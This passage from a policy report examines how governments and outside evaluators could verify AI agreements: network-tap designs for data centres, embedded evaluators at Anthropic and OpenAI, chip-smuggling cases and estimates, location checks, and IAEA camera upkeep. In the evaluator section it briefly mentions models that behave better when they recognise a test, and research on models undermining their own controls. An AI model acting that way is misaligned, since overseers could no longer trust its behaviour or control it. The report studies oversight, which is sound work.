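| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Adversarial, and hard for other countries to check |

Baker and colleagues argue that any one of the six layers, if complete, could verify compliance by itself, so using several would provide redundancy. If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, one violation in 64 would escape all six. But the layers may not be independent. A government that frightened its staff into silence could defeat both interviews and whistleblowing, and one violation in 16 would then escape the other four.

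Hidden data centres are hard to find by any of these methods. Satellite pictures can help, but Scher and Thiergart expect tracking the chips to work better, because few companies can make them and a covert project might be spread over many small buildings. They note that a site with 5,000 chips might be able to contribute to a large training run. A project needing 100,000 chips could then use 20 sites of that size, none of which would look unusual.

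### A design in which no secrets leave the building

Cankaya's working paper describes in more detail how two hostile governments could check each other's data centres. It assumes that each would cheat if it could and would also use the inspections to steal the other's AI models.

Inspectors install network taps on the cables that connect groups of servers to the outside. A tap converts each batch of incoming requests and outgoing answers into a hash, a short string that acts as a fingerprint. Changing the data would change the hash, but nobody can work out the data from the hash. Because the tap cannot interpret the data and nobody can reprogram it, hackers have very little to attack.

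The hashes then leave the building over an optical fibre. A glass splitter gives the operator an identical copy, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The operator keeps the original data, or a way to regenerate it, and lists what each batch contained.

Weeks or years later, the inspectors can pick some of the hashes at random and ask the operator to load the data behind them into a sealed set of computers inside the operator's facility. Some of these computers belong to the operator and some to the inspecting side. The computers check that the data matches the hashes, repeat the computation, and screen it for violations, such as an unapproved model or a forbidden use.

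Both sides' computers must agree before any result can leave. If they find no violation, the result contains little more than the list of hashes checked; otherwise, it can identify the suspicious hashes. Customer conversations, code, training data and model weights never leave, even in encrypted form. Separate sensors monitor for radio signals or sounds that might carry secrets out, and can send only an alarm.

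The design does not need a chip that both governments trust. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build such shared electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In this design, each side trusts only its own computers, and either side can inspect the shared parts, such as glass fibres, under a microscope.

Cankaya expects potential violators to fear exposure, so the system does not have to catch every violation. Cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the harm from exposure exceeds the expected gain. If exposure would do a government 20 times as much harm as the good it hoped to gain by cheating, any chance of detection above 5% should be enough to deter it. This reasoning is sound for a government that values the agreement, but it fails if cheating would bring a military lead so decisive that exposure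 would not matter.

Ambiguous results could also weaken deterrence. An operator that cannot produce the data behind a hash has failed the check, but if the repeated computation gives a different answer, the operator may have lied or a machine may have malfunctioned. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of computations a day. If it screened two million and one in a million failed for innocent reasons, there would be two false alarms a day, and each could look like a treaty violation. If governments dismissed them all, a cheat could blame a malfunction too, so the two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate.

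The system also works only if all data entering or leaving passes through the tapped cables. Guards, cameras and inspections would have to ensure this, and the paper leaves the secure installation of the equipment for later work. It presents the design as a draft for engineers to check for mistakes. Nobody has yet shown that the complete system works.

### How soon could governments use these methods?

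Scher and Thiergart think that governments could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, although most of the methods the two discuss need years of research. They argue that access could replace some of this technology, because a government that let inspectors walk around its data centres and question its staff would have less need of monitoring devices. They estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in under two years and add it to existing chips.

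Harack and colleagues are less optimistic about the present, judging that governments could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Their deliberately pessimistic assumptions are that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, and that the rules have to cover secret military and intelligence work without exposing it. Even after five years, they expect only limited success in verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons, which move around and which governments are reluctant to open to inspection.

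Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, but that a determined government could get around the chip features, network taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress on them. Cankaya wants a system that engineers can build largely from existing parts and install within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1% of the cost of the monitored hardware. Nobody has tested whether a working version could meet these targets.

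| Method | Possible now | Still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Yes, if governments admit inspectors | A reliable record of chip supply |
| Whistleblowing and interviews | Yes | Protection for staff, and evidence of how often violations come to light |
| Re-running declared computations | Only where the operator will share its secrets | Computers that both sides trust, or a design like Cankaya's |
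| Network taps and sensors | No | Devices, software and attempts by friendly experts to defeat them |
| Secure features inside chips | Partly, for ordinary cybersecurity | Protection against governments, and probably new chips |

These works agree, but they are less independent of one another than they appear. Scher also co-authored the Oxford report, Miles Brundage worked on that report and the one by Baker and colleagues, and Cankaya thanks Scher and Baker for their comments. A few specialists have produced most of this research, and hardly any of their estimates have been tested at a real data centre with an uncooperative owner.

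### What these methods would miss

All of these monitoring methods work best on projects that need a great many chips. Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude smaller projects, which spares universities and ordinary businesses from monitoring. But the amount of computing needed for a given result falls as researchers find better algorithms. If a dangerous system needed 10,000 chips for three months today and the requirement halved every year, three years from now it would need only 1,250 chips for the same three months. A rule that covered only sites with at least 5,000 chips would then miss it.

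Inspectors could lower the limit each year, but this would place more sites under monitoring, and eventually more harmless users. They would also have to know about the new algorithm. Power meters would not detect a researcher developing an idea on a whiteboard or testing it on a few chips, and she could take the idea to another country without writing it down.

Measuring the computing used to train a model also becomes less informative once the model exists, because running it takes far fewer chips than training it. A thief with a copy of the weights might never need a large data centre. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on the first and largest stage of training, but accept that future agreements may also have to cover later training and everyday use. They suggest that the safest way to do that is to keep the weights inside a closely monitored data centre.

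### Should anyone monitor the researchers?

The best argument for monitoring researchers directly is that monitoring chips can reveal a project only after somebody has decided to run it. Plans, messages and early experiments could reveal it sooner, and might be the only trace of an idea that needs little computing. An insider copying model weights would also leave traces in access records, even if the theft put no unusual load on the chips. Bostrom's suggestion of monitoring scientists in a few dangerous fields could apply here, since few people work on the most advanced systems.

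To be sure of detecting a new idea, a monitor would have to follow researchers home and read their private messages, which would approach universal surveillance. Talented researchers could also move to less intrusive employers, as Gronvall feared biologists would.

Monitoring by the employer could suppress evidence, because people who expect their employer to read their messages are less likely to report the company. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the company had dismissed them over their contacts with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones.

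A narrower approach would record particular acts instead of people's whole working day. A company could log every attempt to copy model weights, start a very large training run or switch off a safeguard, and require a second person to approve it. This resembles the two-person rule in biology, but is easier to follow because the second person does not have to put on a pressurised suit. It would help most against insiders, and hardly at all if the company's leaders had ordered the forbidden work.

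Whistleblowers can report things that no device records. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. The chance of a report depends heavily on how many people know of a violation. If each of them had an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 18% with ten people and 87% with a hundred. As AI systems take over more of the research, reports could become less likely when they are most needed, because fewer people may need to know of a violation.

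### The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with continuing access but is not on its staff. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause harm while the company is still using it internally. It adds that the danger may also lie in the company's procedures, and that a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo Research's business is evaluating AI systems, so it stands to gain from such access, but the arguments about internal use and company procedures hold whoever does the evaluating.

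In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited anonymous sources who said that both companies, in negotiations as late as 5 October, wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

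On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged files or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. Other evaluators start with less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

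A separate METR project, begun before the pledge, shows the value and limits of such access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. An outsider relying on Anthropic's published report would have had much less basis for that conclusion.

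Readers cannot check most of the evidence behind METR's related study of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, though redaction also helps Anthropic protect its trade secrets. METR did list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

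OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations. Their terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Work and access | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their own controls | OpenAI selects the employees they may interview |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | No publication of results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
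| METR | Looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward | Confined to that run in the first phase |
| Goodfire | Analysing the internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the Apollo team's access as limited in scope. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold material for security, technical or commercial reasons, but agreed not to do so merely because the material was unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

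Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. The unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce will publish a list of its requests and whether OpenAI agreed to each.

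Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, makes a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She points out that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such work yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen.

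The critics are right about the promise, because an evaluator who sees only agreed models, dates and people can test a company's claims but is unlikely to discover a project the company wants to hide. Anthropic's arrangement comes closer, though there too the company chose its evaluator and could end the arrangement. If the institution itself is under suspicion, an evaluator it invited is in a weaker position than an inspector with legal powers.

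### What governments require

The White House accord of September 2026 does not provide such powers. Companies that signed it pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but the accord is voluntary and lets them decide who pays, what the evaluator sees and who receives the report. OpenAI presents its four pilots as part of its commitments under the accord, so a company can apparently claim to comply while giving evaluators much less than employee-like access.

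The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. These powers could expose a company that misdescribed its model, but only if the Commission knows the model exists. In the United States, an audit law such as the one in Illinois can make outside review a legal duty, which is harder for a company to abandon than a pledge.

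## How well can the movement of equipment be tracked?

Even an inspector with strong legal powers can examine only the equipment she knows about. Smuggling is therefore an objection to laboratory monitoring, because flawless video of one room proves little if someone can remove equipment or dangerous material from it, or equip a second room that nobody films.

Cameras can help with leakage from a declared site, which has doors, guards and an inventory. Hidden supply may never involve a monitored room, because a buyer can have equipment delivered directly to an undeclared site. Manufacturers, shippers and customs officers hold most of the evidence about those deliveries.

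### Chips, fermenters and vials

Objects are easiest to track when they are large and expensive, come from few makers and are hard to use secretly. Advanced AI chips meet most of these conditions. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of Nvidia's. A typical server with eight chips weighs more than 100 kilograms and draws about 10 kilowatts. A site with 5,000 chips, which might be enough to contribute to a large training run, would need 625 servers and more than 6 megawatts of power, roughly the average use of 5,000 American homes. The operator would also have to remove the heat.

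Biology equipment is much more ordinary. UNMOVIC's *Twenty-first quarterly report* (2005) lists 405 fermenters, bioreactors and similar tanks that inspectors had recorded in Iraq, along with 259 biosafety cabinets and glove boxes. Many companies make this equipment for legitimate uses, and laboratories sell it secondhand.

Pathogen samples are even harder to track because they multiply. A bacterium that divides every half hour can have more than a million descendants after ten hours, so even if a stolen tube is recovered, the thief may still have cultures grown from it.

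The high price of chips gives their makers a reason to keep good sales records, but it also makes smuggling more profitable. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, lists one seller's roughly 2,000 chips at about $50 million from the manufacturer and $103 million on resale.

| | Advanced AI chips | Biology equipment | Pathogen samples |
|---|---|---|---|
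| Size | Heavy servers, though one chip on a card fits in a bag | From bench-top machines to tanks of several thousand litres | A small tube |
| Price | Roughly $25,000 to $50,000 per chip | From modest to very high | Often little or nothing between laboratories |
| Makers | A handful | Many, in many countries | Many come from nature or existing collections |
| Second-hand market | Active and partly illegal | Large and mostly legal | Laboratories share samples for research |
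| Replacing a lost item | The owner must obtain another chip | Usually easy | A laboratory can grow more |
| Visibility in use | Heavy demand for power and cooling | Low for small machines | Very low |

### What happened to Iraq's equipment

The largest recorded leakage of equipment from monitored sites began after the monitors had left. UNMOVIC inspected 411 Iraqi sites between November 2002 and March 2003, then withdrew shortly before the American-led invasion. It could not return to check its inventories, so its analysts examined satellite images of 378 of the sites.

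By May 2005 they had found that 109 sites had lost equipment or materials. Everything under monitoring had gone from 52 sites and some of it from 44, while the other 13 had lost things that Iraq had stored outdoors. From Iraq's declarations and its own inspections, UNMOVIC knew that the 109 sites had held about 7,900 dual-use items: 130 biological, 4,780 chemical and 3,000 related to missiles. It did not show that all 7,900 had disappeared. The losses also varied greatly by type:

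| Equipment | Removed | Recorded in all of Iraq | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety cabinets and glove boxes | 14 | 259 | 5% |
| Fermenters, bioreactors and jacketed tanks | 37 | 405 | 9% |
| Chemical reactor vessels | 53 | 98 | 54% |
| Machines for making missile hardware | 289 | 340 | 85% |
| Missile subsystems and components | 1,453 | 1,611 | 90% |

Only 12 of the 109 sites were biological. UNMOVIC suggested that these sites had lost less because they were smaller and probably had better local guards. But satellite images show a demolished factory or an empty yard much more easily than a centrifuge missing from an intact building, and UNMOVIC drew no conclusions about the contents of undamaged buildings. The true losses of biology equipment could therefore be higher.

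UNMOVIC asked neighbouring governments whether any of the equipment had turned up. Iran answered that no scrap had reached its scrapyards, Saudi Arabia had not replied, and UNMOVIC could not find out where everything had gone. Charles Duelfer, who had led the American search for Iraqi weapons, saw a small but not negligible risk that Iraqi material or expertise would help another country's weapons programme. He thought any surprise discovery would most likely be biological, because biological work needs only small facilities and leaves few signs.

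Without the inventories, nobody would have known that 37 tanks were missing, but the inventories could not stop anyone from taking the tanks or show where they went. The losses are also weak evidence of how well tracking works while inspectors are present, because they happened during an invasion and its aftermath.

### Tags, seals and controlled exits

UNSCOM meant to track every item on its equipment lists in Iraq until its disposal. Tags let inspectors identify each item on their next visit. A serial number can also identify an item, but a plain label is easy to copy, so a good tag has features that are hard to reproduce and breaks if anyone removes it.

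By October 1994, according to the United Nations, inspectors had tagged all the missile and chemical equipment they had identified but were still tagging biology equipment. They expected to need separate monitoring plans for about 75 biological sites, compared with 50 chemical and 30 missile sites, even though biology was supposedly the smallest-scale of the three fields. They also found it particularly hard to get complete information from Iraq about biology.

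In 2004 UNMOVIC asked outside experts from five countries to review the biological part of the plan. They recommended removing some equipment from the list, defining the rest more clearly and concentrating on machines for producing, processing and spreading biological agents. A shorter list is easier to keep accurate. But the panel was thinking of Iraq's former weapons programme, and a list aimed at bulk production could omit the small machines needed to work with a pandemic virus.

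A tamper-indicating seal suits equipment that nobody should use. An inspector can seal the door of an idle fermenter or a rack of switched-off chips and check months later whether the seal is intact. A broken seal shows that somebody opened the door but not what they removed, and the inspector may discover it too late. Sealing a freezer that staff open ten times a day would be useless unless an inspector was there to replace the seal each time.

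Controlled exits work for equipment in daily use. A data centre could send everything out through one loading door, where guards compare each server with the repair records. A single card would be easier to carry out, but somebody who took one every day would need nearly 14 years to collect 5,000. The same kind of check would stop someone from removing a large fermenter, but it would offer little protection against the theft of a vial, because guards would have to search every worker thoroughly every day for an object smaller than a finger.

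### Chips that went past export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports what prosecutors called the first conviction for diverting AI hardware. Alan Hao Hsu bought Nvidia chips through a company with almost no assets, paid for them with more than $50 million that prosecutors traced to China, and gave false descriptions in the shipping documents.

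A much larger case followed in March 2026. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes an indictment over $2.5 billion worth of servers that a company in Southeast Asia bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth reached China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the manufacturer is widely believed to be Super Micro Computer, which prosecutors have not charged. Of the three defendants, the broker Willy Sun has since pleaded guilty, Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges, and the third is a fugitive.

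Inspections did not stop the scheme. In August 2025 the manufacturer's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's storage site, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas, that the real machines were already in China, and that Sun and others prepared some of the replicas for a later Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras filmed the preparations. The footage is strong evidence against the people in it, but it could have protected the inspection only if someone independent of the buyer had watched it in time.

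Inspectors could have learned more by switching on some of the machines. Recent Nvidia chips contain a secret key that can be used to verify their identity, which an empty shell would lack. If a tenth of the servers at a site were fake, testing 30 at random would give a 96% chance of finding at least one. If one in 100 were fake, inspectors would need to test about 300 for a 95% chance. Servers in storage have no power, so a rule could require buyers to install them by a certain date or provide a way to test them.

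Other smuggling cases are smaller or newer. Taiwanese prosecutors have charged nine people and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China, EconoTimes reports. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* mentions an arrest in California involving $300 million worth of servers. By November 2026, US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

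Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion. In December 2026, he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells to computer makers that then sell to data centres and cloud companies.

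### How many chips did smugglers move?

The prosecutions do not show how many shipments went undetected. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the total had reached 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

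Epoch AI combined two calculations to estimate how many AI chips had been smuggled into China. The first began with public allegations covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents, reduced that total to account for false claims and chips that never arrived, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second estimated the number of dealers inside China and how many chips each sold. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 respectively. The similar results are mildly reassuring, but both calculations count some of the same chips and use some of the same news reports.

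The Super Micro case, with about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and the Megaspeed case, with about 111,000, account for nearly 90% of the alleged total. Prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, by mid-November 2026. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that investigators have detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%. If the known cases delivered 150,000 H100-equivalents, the true total would be about 188,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch AI based its median of 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling.

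The other estimates are not independent checks either. Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, started from the CNAS figure to reach an estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

These numbers show that large supplies can get past a national export control, even for one of the easiest kinds of dual-use equipment to track, but not how many chips would escape an international agreement on AI. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, and many of them may be running in data centres that the Chinese government knows about and could declare. The defendants had to deceive American officials and companies, whereas a government hiding chips in violation of a treaty could control its own customs service.

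Most of the alleged diversions took place before anyone had installed the servers in a monitored data centre, so better cameras at the exit would not have caught them. The cases therefore provide little evidence about leakage from such centres.

### Comparing sales with stock

Sales records can reveal a gap between what a customer bought and what it can show inspectors. UNSCOM used this comparison, called a material balance, for growth medium in Iraq. According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's survey of its sites found only about 86,000. Some of the remaining chips, roughly 50,000, might have been in transit or at another legitimate site, so the gap justifies an investigation but doesn't prove smuggling.

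MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with the Singaporean authorities in June. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, after some of its attempts to inspect shipments were blocked. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China but was still looking into it, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

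Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with smuggling, though countries also record the same trade differently for innocent reasons. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments in trade data, worth about $13.4 million in total. That is about 0.4% of the difference Epoch AI found, which suggests that shipment records alone reveal only a small part of the illicit trade.

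A worldwide register of chips would need to be very accurate. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3% of the world's stock, the total is about 22 million. An error of 1% would leave 220,000 unaccounted for, enough for 44 hidden sites with 5,000 each. Random errors might partly cancel out, but a dishonest operator's false entries would all be in its own favour. The register would also have to record scrapped chips, preferably with a witness to their destruction.

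The second-hand market also makes equipment harder to track. Nvidia says it tracks resales and refuses to support or repair restricted products (Maruccia, 2025, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). Refusing repairs should make smuggled chips less useful over time, but buyers were evidently still willing to pay a large premium for them.

The UN plan for Iraq required both Iraq and the exporting country to report sales of dual-use items once sanctions ended. To go unnoticed, a false Iraqi declaration would have to match the foreign government's report. The same arrangement could help track large fermenters and other specialised machines, but it would be hard to extend to common laboratory equipment without overwhelming officials with reports of legitimate purchases. It would also miss anything bought from a local dealer. Sales records are least useful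 for tracking pathogens, because a person can grow them without buying anything that reveals what they are growing.

### Checking a chip's location by the speed of light

A chip's location can be checked remotely. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip. The chip uses its secret key to send a reply that proves its identity, and the server measures how long the exchange takes.

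No signal can travel faster than light, at about 300,000 kilometres per second. If the reply takes t seconds, the signal has travelled to the chip and back in that time, so the chip can be no more than 300,000 × t ÷ 2 kilometres away. A valid reply in 5 milliseconds would place a chip within 750 kilometres of a server in Singapore. The chip could not be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because light would need more than 17 milliseconds for the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third more slowly, so the real limit is tighter.

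The method can show that a chip is near a server, but a slow reply does not show that it is far away, because busy networks and indirect cables also cause delays. A reply to a server in Singapore within 20 milliseconds would place the chip within 3,000 kilometres, a circle that includes both Malaysia and Shenzhen. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply helps. Using several servers also helps, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. Sites near a border need servers close by and very quick replies.

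Timing a chip's replies to servers reveals only its approximate location and does not expose its data. Satellite navigation would be a poor substitute, because its signals rarely get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. Researchers have demonstrated the timing method on H100 chips. Transformer cites estimates that the software update would cost less than $1 million and that the method would need 100 to 500 new servers, at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, far less than the value of the hardware in the Super Micro case. Alphabet reportedly uses a similar method to track its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

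The secret key is the main weakness. Scher and Thiergart note that anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. A government might be able to do this, even if ordinary smugglers might not. A chip without an internet connection also cannot reply. The manufacturer would then know that something was wrong, but not whether the chip was in China, broken or in a secure facility that keeps its computers offline. For such facilities, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports location checks, suggests on-site audits as an alternative.

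Companies have disagreed about whether a legal requirement to track chips is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed measures new, untested and possibly infeasible. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the measures, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing. Nvidia also worries that foreign customers will suspect tracked chips of containing back doors, and that some could switch to Chinese suppliers. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia has since developed its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, for detecting diverted chips.

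The US Chip Security Act would require some way of checking where exported chips are. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The March 2026 version would let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead of location checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the Super Micro case supports the point, since the defendants allegedly had time to prepare for the inspectors.

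Knowing where a chip is does not reveal who is using it. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, and every location check would correctly show the chips in Malaysia. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring export licences for chips when the supplier knows that a data centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. To enforce that rule, officials will need the data centre's customer records as well as the location of its chips.

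## Who keeps the cameras working and the recordings trustworthy?

Any camera that runs for years will eventually fail and leave a gap in the record. The monitor may be unable to tell whether a part wore out or someone disabled the camera deliberately. Maintenance is therefore part of verification, because it prevents gaps that would otherwise have to be explained.

A camera that works 99% of the time is not working for about 88 hours a year. If a laboratory needs ten cameras to cover its doors, benches and freezers, and they fail independently, all ten will be working only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). The table compares some ways to raise that percentage.

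| Arrangement for ten views | Time with every view covered | Hours a year with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| One camera per view, each working 99% of the time | 90.4% | 838 |
| One camera per view, each working 99.9% of the time | 99.0% | 87 |
| Two cameras per view, each working 99% of the time | 99.9% | 9 |
| The same, but all on one power supply that fails for 20 hours a year | 99.7% | 29 |

Adding a second ordinary camera to each view works better than buying cameras that fail a tenth as often. But as the last row shows, cameras that share a power supply, network or recorder can all fail together, and adding more of them doesn't prevent this.

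The harm from a gap also depends on what the camera was watching. If footage shows the same sealed, idle fermenter before and after a ten-minute outage, very little can have happened to it, but ten minutes is long enough for someone to take a vial from a freezer.

### How nuclear inspectors keep cameras running

UNSCOM's cameras in Iraq ran for less than four years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has kept cameras running in other people's buildings for decades. In 2021 it maintained more than 1,300. Its totals for other years range from 1,250, at 250 facilities in 33 countries (IAEA, *Equipment Used in Safeguards*), to 1,563 (fact sheet on the American Nuclear Society's website).

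According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), its digital cameras, electronic seals and other field instruments exceeded 99.9% availability in the year to June 2025. The agency calculates availability as one minus the ratio of failures to uses. One failure in 1,000 uses would give 99.9% whether the system was down for a minute or a month, so the figure cannot be converted into hours of missing footage. It also covers equipment faults, so it presumably excludes cases where a government withholds a working camera's recordings.

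The IAEA credits the result to spare components, modular designs and preventive maintenance. It describes scheduled technical visits but gives no standard interval between them. Some cameras transmit to headquarters in Vienna, so staff can notice a deteriorating system before it fails. The IAEA's *Safeguards Surveillance Laboratory* (2015) explains that others store their recordings until an inspector collects them. A fault in one of these could go unnoticed until the next visit. Only about 420 of the 1,250 cameras counted in *Equipment Used in Safeguards* had a remote connection.

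The IAEA says its newer cameras sit in tamper-indicating housings and have batteries that can run them for extended periods without outside power. The agency also had more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities. Inspectors used to send a common type of metal seal back to headquarters to find out whether anyone had opened it. They are now replacing it with one they can check on the spot, so they can question the operator before they leave.

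Replacing old cameras takes years. *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (2014) describes a plan to replace more than 1,200 cameras within four to five years, after more than five years of development and independent checks on suppliers. In August 2025 the agency said it had "almost completed" the move to its current type of camera. This appears to be the same programme, in which case it has taken about twice as long as planned.

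### How the IAEA lost track of Iran's programme

The agency uses cameras and seals to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that nothing relevant changed between inspections. Suppose an inspector weighs a container of uranium in January and seals it. If the seal is intact in June and the film shows nobody opening the container, she can rely on the January weight. If the record has a gap, she has to weigh the uranium again, which works only if it is still there. She has no similar way to count machine parts that a workshop made during the gap and sent elsewhere.

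Under a 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted more cameras than its ordinary inspection agreement required. Some were in workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the deal's voluntary measures. Under a temporary compromise, the IAEA's equipment kept running and its technicians could service it, but the recordings stayed under seal in Iran (IAEA, 2022). The agency hoped to use them to recover its continuity of knowledge if Iran returned to the deal.

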